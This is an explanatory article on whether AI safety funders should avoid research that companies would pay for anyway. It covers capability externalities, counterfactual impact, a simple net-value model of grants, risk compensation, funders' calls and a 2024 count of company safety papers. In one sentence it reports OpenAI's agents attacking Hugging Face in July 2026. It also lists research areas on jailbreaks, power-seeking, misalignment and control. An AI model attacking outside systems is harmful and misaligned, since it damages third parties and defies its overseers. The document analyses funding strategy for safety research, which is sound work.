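# Should funders avoid AI safety research that companies would pay for? Capability externality and counterfactual impact

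## What is the rule against funding what companies would pay for?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals that nobody gave them. The companies that build the most powerful systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do some of this work. Philanthropic foundations and governments pay universities, non-profits and independent researchers to do more, but they cannot fund everything, so they need some way to choose.

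The commercial-demand rule is the advice that funders should not fund safety research that AI companies would pay for anyway. *Commercial demand* means companies' willingness to pay for research, or for its results, out of self-interest. Suppose a researcher asks for a grant to find out how to stop chatbots from insulting users. A company that sells a chatbot wants this too, since insulted customers leave. Under the rule, the researcher should ask the company for the money, and the funder should look for a project that no company would pay for.

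People give two reasons for the advice. The first is that companies mostly want research that makes their products better, so funding it may do harm by speeding up AI progress in general. The second is that companies that want the research will get it done without help, so a grant changes little. Both reasons depend on a few concepts that are easy to state but harder to apply.

### Capabilities as a side effect

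*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps a system withstand attackers and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people spot hazards, such as malicious use or functions hidden inside a model. Alignment research makes the model itself less hazardous, for instance less dishonest or less inclined to seek power. Systemic safety research addresses hazards in the system's surroundings, such as malicious applications of AI. Capability research improves what Hendrycks and Mazeika call general capabilities: a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its ability to make sequences of decisions in typical environments, and its reasoning on typical problems.

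One project can do both. Hendrycks and Mazeika picture a researcher who starts from model A and wants a higher score on some measure of safety. The researcher may arrive at model B, which scores higher on safety and has the same general ability as A. Or the researcher may arrive at model C, which scores higher on safety and is also more intelligent across the board. The gain in general ability between A and C is a *capability externality*, the speeding-up of general AI abilities that a piece of safety research causes as a side effect. (An externality, in economics, is an effect that falls on people outside a transaction.)

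Their example of truthfulness shows how easily this happens. A model can become more truthful by getting more answers right, by becoming better calibrated, so that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right, or by reporting more honestly what it holds to be true. Because getting more answers right is a capability gain, Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

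They do not say that a capability externality is always bad. They think more capable models make fewer mistakes but can also do more damage in the wrong hands. So the claim that such research is harmful also depends on the premise that faster AI progress is worse on balance. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a philanthropic fund for reducing AI risk, gives a common version of this premise in *Our grantmaking process*, saying that faster progress may leave less time to develop safeguards and put them in place. Someone who rejects the premise has no reason to mind a capability externality and can object only that the research is redundant.

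People who accept the premise can still disagree about how much capability gain to tolerate as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the idea of *differential progress*, which means advancing safety relative to capabilities. They ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and suggest that more cautious researchers avoid capability externalities altogether. A method that makes models much less deceptive and slightly better at everything would pass if the funder looks at the balance, but fail if the funder tolerates no capability gains.

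Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in a footnote to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research, and that some work falls in a grey area of being both. A funder who sorts proposals into these two categories will find many that belong in both.

### What a grant adds

The argument that such grants are redundant depends on *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose a grant pays for a tool that detects attacks on chatbots, and the researchers finish it in March. If a company would have released an equally good tool in June, the grant's only impact is three months of earlier protection, called its *time advance*. The impact is larger if the company would have kept its tool to itself, built a worse one, or dropped the project when a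 product deadline approached.

Funders can't observe what would have happened without a grant, so they rely on indirect signs. One is *neglectedness*, meaning how few people or resources already go to a problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika list it with importance and tractability as a factor for choosing problems, reasoning that one more researcher can expect to add less if many people already work on a problem. They say a problem is more likely to be neglected if it fits badly with short-term corporate incentives, lies outside most researchers' skills, concerns rare but highly consequential events, concerns the far future, or seems unserious to other researchers.

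The commercial-demand rule reverses the feature about corporate incentives. If a poor fit with those incentives makes neglect more likely, then by the laws of probability a good fit makes it less likely. The list doesn't show how much less likely, which is an empirical question. A problem can fit corporate incentives well and still be neglected because few people have the skills to work on it, or because the work only brings benefits after a rare disaster.

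Neglectedness also describes a whole problem rather than the individual project a grant would fund. If fifty people work on defending chatbots against attack but all pursue the same three ideas, a proposal for a fourth would have a large counterfactual impact even though the field is crowded. Conversely, a field with almost nobody in it can contain a project that a company plans to finish next month, so a grant for that project would have little counterfactual impact.

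### Who gives the advice

Delaney and colleagues make a mild version of the redundancy argument. They surveyed the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, partly to help other funders, and they warn that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do "might waste resources by duplicating efforts." They also argue for diversification. Since nobody knows which approach to safety will work, outside money would ideally support different approaches from the companies' own, so that they don't all fail together. This second argument would hold even if companies left plenty of work undone in the areas they favour, because it concerns the range of approaches and not the number of people working on each.

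Their report also considers three incentives for companies to do safety research. The research may protect a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. A funder who wants to know whether companies would pay for a project can start by checking it against each incentive, and the answers will often differ. For example, a method for explaining a model's decisions to a regulator may help a company comply with regulation without making its product more useful.

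They write that their survey cannot identify good grants on its own, because it leaves out how promising the research is, whether it has other benefits, whether it might cause harm, and whether the particular institution is well placed to do or fund it. They list harm as a separate question and don't suggest that commercial demand answers it. They also count additional benefits in a project's favour, so on their view, usefulness to a company's customers might even be a small reason to fund it.

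The closest statement of the rule is in *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. The post warns funders that a grant may well achieve little if it pays for research close to what AI companies are "incentivized to do anyway". The warning rests on an argument that companies fund safety until another dollar would earn them more elsewhere, so outside work of the same kind mostly replaces theirs.

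The writer considers the advice weaker for research that guards against human extinction or similar catastrophe and does little for a company's commercial interests. The advice is aimed particularly at work that an AI lab might produce within a couple of months. The writer does not accuse funders of making this mistake on a large scale, since until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work that bore on the gravest risks. In the writer's view, that changed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. Companies now see a stronger commercial case for safety and security, so the rule covers more research than it did a year ago. The writer would rather see money go to political advocacy and to methods for verifying international treaties on AI.

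*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* treats harm as a separate consideration. A footnote mentions that some safety work has applications to AI capability and that this may be a more significant downside than the ones the post analyses. The writer never argues that companies' interest in research means it must have such applications.

That inference from demand to harm is hard to find in writing. The closest example is a remark by Hendrycks and Mazeika that users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy users' preferences on ordinary tasks may just make it smarter. This connects what customers want with general capabilities, but only for one kind of training, and Hendrycks and Mazeika do not extend it to everything a company might buy. They recommend that researchers measure the side effect on capabilities, which would be unnecessary if a company's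 interest were enough to establish it.

### What funders publish

If funders followed the commercial-demand rule as policy, it would probably appear in their calls for proposals, where applicants learn what will get them rejected. Several of the main funders have published such calls.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund goes furthest in guarding against harm. Its managers try to screen out grants with a high enough chance of large downside risks. They are particularly concerned about work that may contribute to significantly faster AI progress, and they also worry about "safety-washing", research that makes dangerous AI look safe and breeds complacency. A manager scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers add their own scores, and the fund approves a grant if the average clears a threshold it puts at roughly 2.5 to 3. Managers can therefore rate a grant as worse than nothing, as one would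 expect them to do for a project they think speeds up AI.

The fund says less about industry interest. It explains its "marginal impact" criterion in terms of whether an applicant can make good use of more money. For example, a researcher who does fine work on $100,000 may not know what to do with millions. The fund's criteria do not include whether OpenAI would have paid for the same work.

The fund comes close to that question in its appeal to donors. *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that company labs favour safety research that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities, and largely neglect areas such as the theory of alignment. It says that funding academics, non-profits and training programmes increases the number of specialists "beyond what industry would fund on its own." This applies reasoning about counterfactual impact to whole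 research areas and to people. But the appeal also mentions with approval that company labs later adopted some methods that outsiders had developed, so the managers evidently regard eventual commercial demand for methods as a success, provided outsiders developed them first.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks to humanity's survival. According to the newer fund's introduction, *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, the Long-Term Future Fund made hundreds of grants over five years to reduce AI risk, totaling more than $20 million.

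In 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation since succeeded by Coefficient Giving, issued its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which offered up to $1 million per project over up to two years. It covered four research directions: measuring risks, better techniques for human feedback (people's judgements of a model's outputs, which developers use to train it), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and truthful and honest AI. Applicants had to explain their steps, the outcome they hoped for, and how that outcome would make a catastrophe less likely, and the foundation said it would examine the last part critically. In the request itself, the foundation did not ask whether a company would do the work anyway or whether the work might speed up AI.

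Two of the foundation's four directions, training on human preferences and making models more truthful, were close to the examples that Hendrycks and Mazeika used a year later to warn about capability externalities. In the truthfulness direction, the foundation even asked for models that keep their good performance on standard benchmarks. It feared that developers would deploy unsafe systems if safe ones were significantly costlier or slower to build, so a safety method that ruined performance would go unused. On this reasoning, a company's willingness to adopt a method is part of the method's value.

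Open Philanthropy's next large call, its *Request for Proposals* (2025), set aside about $40 million for 21 research areas over five months. Stars marked eight areas the foundation was especially eager to fund, and daggers marked three where proposals would face a high bar. The first starred area was work on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers tried to prevent, so developers already care about the problem. A strict reading of the commercial-demand rule would therefore have ranked the area near the bottom.

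The daggers look just as odd under the rule. The foundation gave one to new "moonshots" for aligning AI systems far more intelligent than people, and another to more transparent kinds of language model. It said that proposals for these models need not compete with mainstream designs. Companies presumably have little commercial reason to do either kind of work. The September 2026 post lists ambitious alignment research among the things still worth funding.

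Open Philanthropy's call shows that a leading funder was willing to put a commercially interesting topic at the top of its list without saying whether companies would have paid for it. This is not evidence that the foundation had considered the rule and rejected it. The foundation said its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew well, and did not claim to be ranking the most important research. Adversarial testing of language models was also a busy field in 2025, and a foundation that wants to spend $40 million in five months needs applicants.

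Companies were paying outsiders for similar work at the time. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, runs the *AI Safety Fund*, which has distributed two rounds of grants for independent research, including research towards standard outside evaluations of what advanced models can do. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund puts the original commitment at $10 million and describes the AI Safety Fund's main focus as tests for dangerous capabilities and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming overlaps a good deal with the search for jailbreaks, so the grants are fairly direct evidence of commercial demand, though we can infer little from $10 million spread across an industry about what any one company would have spent on any one project.

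The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leans towards funding work that industry would find useful, contrary to the rule. Its Alignment Project, a fund it launched with partners in 2025, judges whether proposals are relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver. On actionability, UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* asks applicants to consider how their research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs", so usefulness to a company can help an application. The criteria address redundancy only indirectly, by asking proposals to fill gaps in knowledge and go beyond incremental improvements. The institute also asks applicants to consider "potential risks", but this comes under feasibility and seems to mean risks to completing the project. None of the five criteria mentions speeding up AI.

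Commercial use is one of the project's selling points. Companies may apply for grants, subject to extra terms, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* offers successful applicants access to venture capital "to accelerate commercial alignment solutions." Ministers also had an economic motive. A UK government press release presented alignment as a way to overcome lack of trust, one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. This should trouble anyone who accepts the charge of harm, because wider adoption brings AI companies more revenue and more reason to build.

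The Alignment Project also makes it harder to tell whether companies would pay for a given piece of research, because companies are among its funders. The UK AI Security Institute lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as backers, alongside governments and charities, and the Alignment Project's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Anthropic's contribution shows that it will contribute something to alignment research in general, but not that it would have paid for any of those projects by itself, which is what matters under the rule.

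None of these documents contains the commercial-demand rule. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund publishes a criterion about harm and reasons about what industry neglects, but it does not tell applicants that industry interest counts against them. Open Philanthropy's two calls include neither test, and the UK institute treats industry's needs as a point in a proposal's favour. Grantmakers don't decide by published criteria alone. A manager who believes a company will finish the same project next month can give it a low score without any written policy, and there is no public record of such judgements.

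The rule appears mostly in informal advice, and the people who give it do not all mean the same thing by it. A grantmaker in 2025 with a strong proposal on jailbreaks could have heard that the work would help companies sell better chatbots, that companies would do it themselves by the summer, or that companies' interest was the best sign that anyone would ever use the results. All three responses start from the fact that companies want the work. The disagreement is over whether commercial demand is a sign that research is harmful, redundant, both, or neither.

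## Which two objections does the rule combine?

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch counted commercial interest against research for two different reasons. He ranked ten areas of AI research by how much they might help protect humanity from extinction, or from something morally comparable, and gave each area marks out of ten that he calls "entirely subjective." *Helpfulness* is his estimate of whether the services that grow out of an area will make such a catastrophe less likely, given that anyone can use the results for any purpose. *Neglect* is the gap between the technical progress an area has made and the progress he thinks it needs, so an area with many researchers can still count as neglected if they have made little progress. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

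Critch gave these marks to five of the ten areas:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal agent decides) | 3/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
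| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

Preference learning means teaching an AI system what people want, in a form the system can act on. Critch gave it 1/10 for helpfulness because he thought companies would mostly use it to model consumers well enough to sell them products and advertisements. He expected progress to bring AI products to market sooner without doing much for humanity's survival. He made a similar objection to AI alignment generally, arguing that progress there speeds up the release of powerful systems and leaves society less time to agree on treaties governing their use.

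He also gave preference learning a neglect score of 1/10 in 2020, falling to 0/10 in 2030, because the advertising industry had always needed it. If a new way of training AI replaced the current one, he expected preference learning for it to follow soon.

Robustness research helps a system keep working when conditions differ from its training data. Critch marked it down for helpfulness partly because companies would use it to release more products faster, and partly because he thought researchers in the field seldom think hard about society and so miss the consequences of what they are helping to build. He scored its neglect low because tech companies can't roll out AI products that aren't robust, which gives them a strong incentive to pay for the research.

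Commercial interest lowers the helpfulness mark because companies will use the results to move faster, and it lowers the neglect mark because companies will do the work themselves. The first is the harm objection and the second is the redundancy objection. They weaken each other, because if advertisers will develop preference learning anyway, one more researcher can't bring products to market much sooner.

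Critch's scores for interpretability show that he treated the two objections separately. He expected companies to want interpretability badly because it would help their developers work faster, and he forecast that its neglect score would fall from 6/10 to 2/10. Yet he gave it 8/10 for helpfulness because he thought it would help developers avoid misjudging their own systems, help outsiders hold them accountable, and perhaps make treaties between countries easier. He added that he might lose enthusiasm if all the work became commercial or military. Agent foundations, the area he expected to stay most neglected, got only 3/10 for helpfulness.

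Critch had considered both questions before. The ranking grew out of a long report he wrote with David Krueger. According to *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, they repeatedly urge researchers in it to consider whether their work could do harm, for instance by speeding up the deployment of powerful AI. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he discussed which alignment problems industry would solve on its own.

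### A simple model of a grant

A little arithmetic shows how the two objections interact. The model here is this reference's own:

Net value = (1 − ds) × s − (1 − dc) × c + R

- **s** is the safety gain from a project, supposing nobody else would have done the work.
- **c** is the harm from its capability externality, on the same supposition.
- **ds** is the displacement share of the safety gain: the part of it, from 0 to 1, that others would have produced anyway in time for it to matter.
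- **dc** is the displacement share of the harm.
- **R** is the value, positive or negative, of what companies do with freed resources, meaning the money and staff they no longer need for a task because outsiders have done it.

The units don't matter as long as s, c and R share them. The first term is close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard that safety research should improve safety more than it would have improved by default. The second term measures harm against the same default.

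Suppose a project has a safety gain of 10 and a capability harm of 4, and for now that companies save nothing, so R is 0. If nobody else would have done the work, both displacement shares are 0 and the net value is 10 − 4 = 6. If companies would have produced nine-tenths of the effect anyway, both shares are 0.9. The project then adds only a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the harm, so its net value is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

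The redundancy objection is right about this project. The grant looked worth 6 but is worth only 0.6. However, its harm is also a tenth of what it seemed, which weakens the objection based on harm.

The same is true of a project that is bad on balance. With a gain of 10 and a harm of 12, the net value is −2 when nobody else would have done the work and −0.2 when both shares are 0.9. A funder who mistakenly pays for such a project therefore does little damage if the work is redundant.

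When the shares are equal and R is 0, the formula reduces to (1 − d) × (s − c), where d is the common share. Since 1 − d can't be negative, equal displacement can shrink the result but not reverse its sign, which depends on whether the gain exceeds the harm.

The natural starting assumption is that the displacement share is the same for the gain and the harm, because both come from the same piece of work. If a company would have written the same paper with the same method, it would have caused both. If there is a 90% chance that the company would have done the whole project, the expected displacement share is 0.9 for each.

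This helps a funder who can't tell whether a company would have done the work. Suppose the funder thinks it equally likely that both shares are 0.9 and that both are 0. The project with a harm of 4 is then worth 3.3 on average, and the project with a harm of 12 is worth −1.1. Nearly all of each figure comes from the case in which no company would have done the work. So the funder can tell whether a project's value is positive or negative by asking whether the project would be good or bad if companies did nothing.

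Redundancy can still be a good reason to reject a grant. The formula leaves out what else the money could fund, and a grant worth 0.6 is a worse choice than one that costs the same and is worth 3. A funder can follow the commercial-demand rule for this reason alone, without believing that the rejected work would do harm.

### When the gain is more redundant than the harm

A project's net value can change from positive to negative if companies would have produced a larger share of its gain than of its harm. The earlier project, with a gain of 10 and a harm of 4, would be worth 6 if no one else would have produced any of the gain or harm. If ds is 0.9 and dc is 0.3, the surviving gain is 1, the surviving harm is 2.8, and the net value is −1.8.

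This could happen if companies hold back a product until it is safe enough to sell. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the point in the comments under Critch's ranking. He suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a system once its reliability reaches some fixed level, in which case more reliability research would have little effect on how reliable released systems are. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example releasing a system when its reliability and speed add up to some total.

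To see why the difference between the two objections matters, suppose a product gains one point of reliability and one point of speed each month, starting from zero, and outside research adds two points of reliability at the start.

- **Fixed reliability:** the company releases at 5 points of reliability. Without the research it releases in month five. With the research it releases in month three, and the product is no more reliable than before.
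- **Combined quality:** the company releases when reliability and speed add up to 10. Without the research it releases in month five, with 5 points of each. With the research it releases in month four, with 6 points of reliability and 4 of speed.

The research brings the release forward in both cases, but the public gets a more reliable product only when the company weighs the qualities together.

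Critch confirmed that he had more or less assumed fixed reliability. He thought reliability dominated real decisions to release technology so much that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. On this view, progress on robustness "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time." In the model's terms, ds is close to 1 because the company would have reached the same reliability by itself, and dc is low because nobody else would have brought the release forward.

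That would be enough to make redundant research harmful, but Critch didn't conclude that it was harmful. He claimed only that contributions to robustness research aren't particularly valuable for humanity's long-term fate, and wrote that he wasn't advocating fear of the research for shortening timelines. He thought it had little value and did modest harm at most, which is consistent with his view that companies would do the work.

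The assumption of fixed reliability fits failures that customers notice, such as a robot dropping things, better than failures that stay hidden until they do serious damage. A commenter called Nisan made this objection under the ranking. Nisan would have believed Critch's claim if passing internal review and not immediately triggering lawsuits meant that an AI product was aligned well enough not to end the world, but doubted that it did. Competition also puts pressure on the standard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. If a company lowers its standard when a rival gets ahead, outside research could make a real difference to how safe its product is on release.

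### When the harm is more redundant than the gain

Companies may also be more likely to cause the harm unaided than to produce the gain. If ds is 0.3 and dc is 0.9, the project with a gain of 10 and a harm of 4 has a surviving gain of 7 and a surviving harm of 0.4, so it is worth 6.6. This is more than the 6 it would be worth if no company were interested, because companies would have caused most of the harm anyway.

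There is a standard economic reason to expect something like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the potential harms fall on people outside the company. If an AI system helps somebody make fake intimate images, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. A company left to itself might therefore do the profitable part of a project and skip the part that protects other people.

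Truthfulness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika used to illustrate capability externalities, could divide in this way. Accuracy is the part of truthfulness that also counts as a general capability, and companies have good reason to improve it because customers notice wrong answers. Customers have a harder time noticing dishonesty, when a model says something it doesn't hold to be true. An outside project that improved both accuracy and honesty might duplicate most of a company's work on accuracy but very little of its work on honesty.

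Critch's scores for research on avoiding side effects follow similar reasoning. He forecast that its neglect would fall only from 5/10 in 2020 to 4/10 in 2030, because legal systems can more easily punish harm with one responsible party than harm from several systems interacting. He thought companies would deal first with accidents, then with harm that one system causes to outsiders, and would give too little attention to harm from interactions between systems.

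Which share is larger varies by project, and small differences between them matter most when redundancy is high. With a gain of 10, a harm of 4 and a ds of 0.9, the net value is negative if dc is below 0.75. If ds is 0.3 instead, the surviving gain is 7, and the net value is positive whatever dc is, because the harm is at most 4. So a funder who is convinced that a company would supply nearly all the safety benefit needs a careful estimate of dc before calling the project good or bad, and can't get one just from the fact that the company wants the research.

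### What companies do with the savings

Redundant work can also do harm through the resources it frees at the company, even when the two shares are equal. If both shares are 0.9, the project with a gain of 10 and a harm of 4 is worth 0.6 before counting R. If the company uses the freed resources in a way that does 0.9 of damage, R is −0.9 and the total is −0.3. The project is bad on balance whenever R is below −0.6.

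The September 2026 post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* makes this argument and also argues that redundant work has a small negative effect. If a talented person does work that a company would otherwise have to pay more for, the company saves money and, according to the post, will probably use it mostly to race faster. Published work can have this effect at every company that uses it.

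Unlike the capability externality, this harm increases with the share of the work the company would have done anyway, because a company can save money only on work it would otherwise have paid for. If nobody would have done the project without the grant, the company frees no resources and R is 0. If the company would have done all of it on the same schedule, both displacement shares are 1 and only R remains in the formula, so the grant effectively gives the company money.

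If the grant is seen as a gift to the company, the harm it can do is limited, because the company can't save more than it would have spent. The writer says in a footnote that this effect doesn't seem that important because companies' safety budgets are small, though it may grow. R needn't be negative either. The writer also grants in the footnotes that saving a company money would be a benefit if the company mostly cares about the good of humanity and pursues it sensibly. A company might also spend the savings on other safety work. If R were 0.9 instead of −0.9, the project would be worth 1.5. The sign and size of R depend on what companies do with the savings, which the formula doesn't determine.

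### Responses to safer systems

Companies may also respond to a safer system by taking more risks with it. Economists call this *risk compensation*, and the usual example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works out how large this effect could be with a single AI lab.

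In the simplest version of the model, outsiders do an amount S of safety work and the lab does none. The lab then chooses the capability C of the system it releases. The lab gets nothing if the system causes a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is how much the lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab therefore chooses C to make (C + k) × e^(−C/S) as large as possible.

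Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, or no release if S is less than k. If the lab releases something, the chance of survival is e^(k/S − 1). If k is 0, this is about 37% however much safety work outsiders do, because the lab uses every improvement to release something more capable. If k is 1, more safety work lowers the chance of survival, from 100% when S is 1 and the lab releases nothing, to about 61% when S is 2 and about 47% when S is 4. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the lab considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

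These results depend heavily on the assumption that the value of capability to the lab rises without limit. *Notes on risk compensation* uses aircraft to show what happens when there is a limit. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, since passengers gain little from flying more recklessly. The post acknowledges that it does not estimate how large the effect is for AI.

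The post separates risk compensation from *crowding out*, in which outside safety work leads the lab to do less of its own. The displacement share already includes crowding out but not risk compensation, which can happen even when the lab would have done no safety work, as in the post's example. A funder could count risk compensation as part of the capability harm, c.

Redundancy weakens this harm too. The harm occurs when a lab releases a more capable system because outsiders have made it safer. If the lab would have made the same improvement anyway, it would also have released the more capable system, so the grant is responsible for very little of the improvement or the release.

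*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes a slower response, in which accidents push companies and governments to take safety more seriously. Research that prevents small, visible accidents removes that push. The writer worries that such work could be slightly harmful if a big enough scare would have led to a treaty before AI systems became able to take over the world. A footnote explains that the harm is only slight because somebody might do the work anyway, which is the same reason for discounting a harm as in the model.

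### How time changes the answer

Companies that want a piece of research may well do it eventually, so a grant's impact often depends on how much sooner it makes the research happen. A displacement share can express this too. If the benefit arrives evenly over the period in which a result matters, the share is 1 minus the ratio of the time gained to the length of that period.

Suppose a grant produces a result three months before a company would have, and the result matters for 36 months. The share is 1 − 3/36, or about 0.92. If the result matters for only 12 months, perhaps because a new kind of AI system will make it obsolete, the share is 1 − 3/12, or 0.75. When the share is applied to both gain and harm, the project with a gain of 10 and a harm of 4 is worth 0.5 if the result matters for 36 months and 1.5 if it matters for 12. The project with a harm of 12 is worth about −0.17 and −0.5,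 respectively.

Short timelines, meaning the expectation that AI will become extremely powerful within a few years, therefore weaken the claim that work is redundant. Someone who expects the decisive period to be over in a year can't dismiss a three-month delay, whether it delays a safeguard or a dangerous advance. This affects the September 2026 post's warning about work that a lab might produce in a couple of months. If the lab took two months, its version would be available for a 0.94 share of a three-year period, but only 0.67 of a six-month period. The share is 0 if the company would finish only after the period ends, even if it fully intends to do the work.

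The same delay can also leave different shares of the benefit and the harm. Suppose the safety result matters for 36 months, but the capability gain matters for only 12 because rivals would soon overtake it. A three-month advance then gives the project a surviving gain of about 0.83 and a surviving harm of 1, for a net value of about −0.17. If the periods are swapped, the surviving gain is 2.5 and the surviving harm is about 0.33, for a net value of about 2.17. A funder who thinks a company would have done the work three months later anyway still has to estimate how long the benefit and the harm would each matter.

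The even spread of benefits is a simplification. If a safeguard matters only on the day of some rare disaster, having it three months early helps only if the disaster falls within those three months or the company needs the extra time to install it. Researchers who get a result early can also start on the next problem early, which can make the earlier result worth more than the formula implies. Christiano focused his answer on timing when a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* raised the dilemma of redundancy and harm about his own research.

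### Which claims fit together

"This research has little value" can mean several things. Christiano considered three reasons Critch might have thought alignment research wouldn't help much: developers would learn to control their systems anyway, they wouldn't release a system until they could control it, or control wouldn't make the outcome much better. He couldn't tell from the ranking which of these, if any, Critch had in mind, and they have different consequences for harm.

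If developers would do the same work anyway, a grant tends to add little value and do little harm, because a large share of both the benefit and the harm would have happened without it. A funder who believes this can turn the project down because the money would do more elsewhere, but has no reason to worry if another funder pays for it.

If developers would hold back a release until they had control, safety research can add little value and still do substantial harm by bringing the release forward, as in the example of fixed reliability. Here the funder has to believe that companies time releases this way and that an earlier release is bad.

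If control wouldn't improve the outcome much, the safety gain, s, is small to begin with, so a project can have little value and still do large harm. For example, a project with a gain of 1 and a harm of 12 that nobody else would have done is worth −11. But this argument requires that the work be fairly unlikely to happen without the grant, so anyone who relies on it can't also claim that companies would have done the same thing at about the same time.

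Claiming that a project has little value because it is redundant, yet does large harm, requires an extra premise. The shares of the gain and the harm that would have happened anyway might be unequal, or the company might put its freed resources to sufficiently damaging use. The raw harm might also be so large that a tenth of it is still large. With a gain of 10, a harm of 100 and both shares at 0.9, the net value is −9. In that case the project was a terrible idea even without considering redundancy, and the funder should be able to explain why it is so dangerous without mentioning that companies want it.

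The objections also call for different behaviour. A funder who thinks a project would do serious harm has a reason to talk the researcher out of it, warn other funders, and perhaps ask the company not to pursue it. A funder who thinks the project is redundant can suggest that the researcher apply to the company, and can still want the project to succeed.

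## Do companies do the safety research they have reason to want?

Funders who reject a grant because a company "would do it anyway" usually assume that companies do the research they stand to gain from. We can test this assumption by working out which kinds of safety research would benefit companies and then looking at what they publish. Delaney and colleagues did this in 2024 for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

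### The 2024 count

They gathered papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on how to build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They searched the three companies' websites and a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review, using certain title words for the server. A paper counted if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there, which gave 80 papers. They then defined eleven research areas and put each paper in the one that fit best.

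| Area | Papers | Share | Forecast of company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training on people's judgements, even where people find it hard to judge) | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability (translating a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand) | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness (acceptable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
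| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 | 3% | Stays low |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models deliberately given a flaw for study) | 1 | 1% | Stays low |
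| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Stays low |
| Control (limiting the damage a model can do even if its goals are wrong) | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. The forecasts are based on the three incentives described earlier: a company's reputation, its need to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products.

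Human feedback does well on all three. Its main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. A chatbot trained this way is much more helpful and less likely to insult its users or tell them how to commit crimes. But the same area includes debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person picks the winner, and which may need years of further work. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to focus on the work in this area that produces results quickly, so the 39% in the table doesn't show that debate has plenty of support.

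Incentives explain companies' interpretability research less well. Most customers will never notice it, though it impresses the engineers a company wants to hire. Regulators may demand explanations of AI decisions, which could encourage a company to prepare early or make it worry that better tools will bring the rules sooner. Understanding a model may help its developers improve it, but nobody can say which improvements will follow. Delaney and colleagues suggested that the large number of papers might reflect the history and values of Anthropic, which wrote 12 of them. The number of papers fits Critch's forecast that interpretability would stop being neglected, but if Delaney and colleagues are right about Anthropic, the cause may not be the one he expected.

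Companies want safety evaluations but may not want them done well. Passing a test reassures customers and regulators, so a company gains from designing one that looks rigorous but is easy to pass. Paying an outside firm to write the tests only partly solves this, because a firm that sets easier tests may get more business. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought it might be worthwhile for governments and philanthropists to fund evaluations "regardless of how much AI companies are doing", which is the opposite of what the commercial-demand rule recommends.

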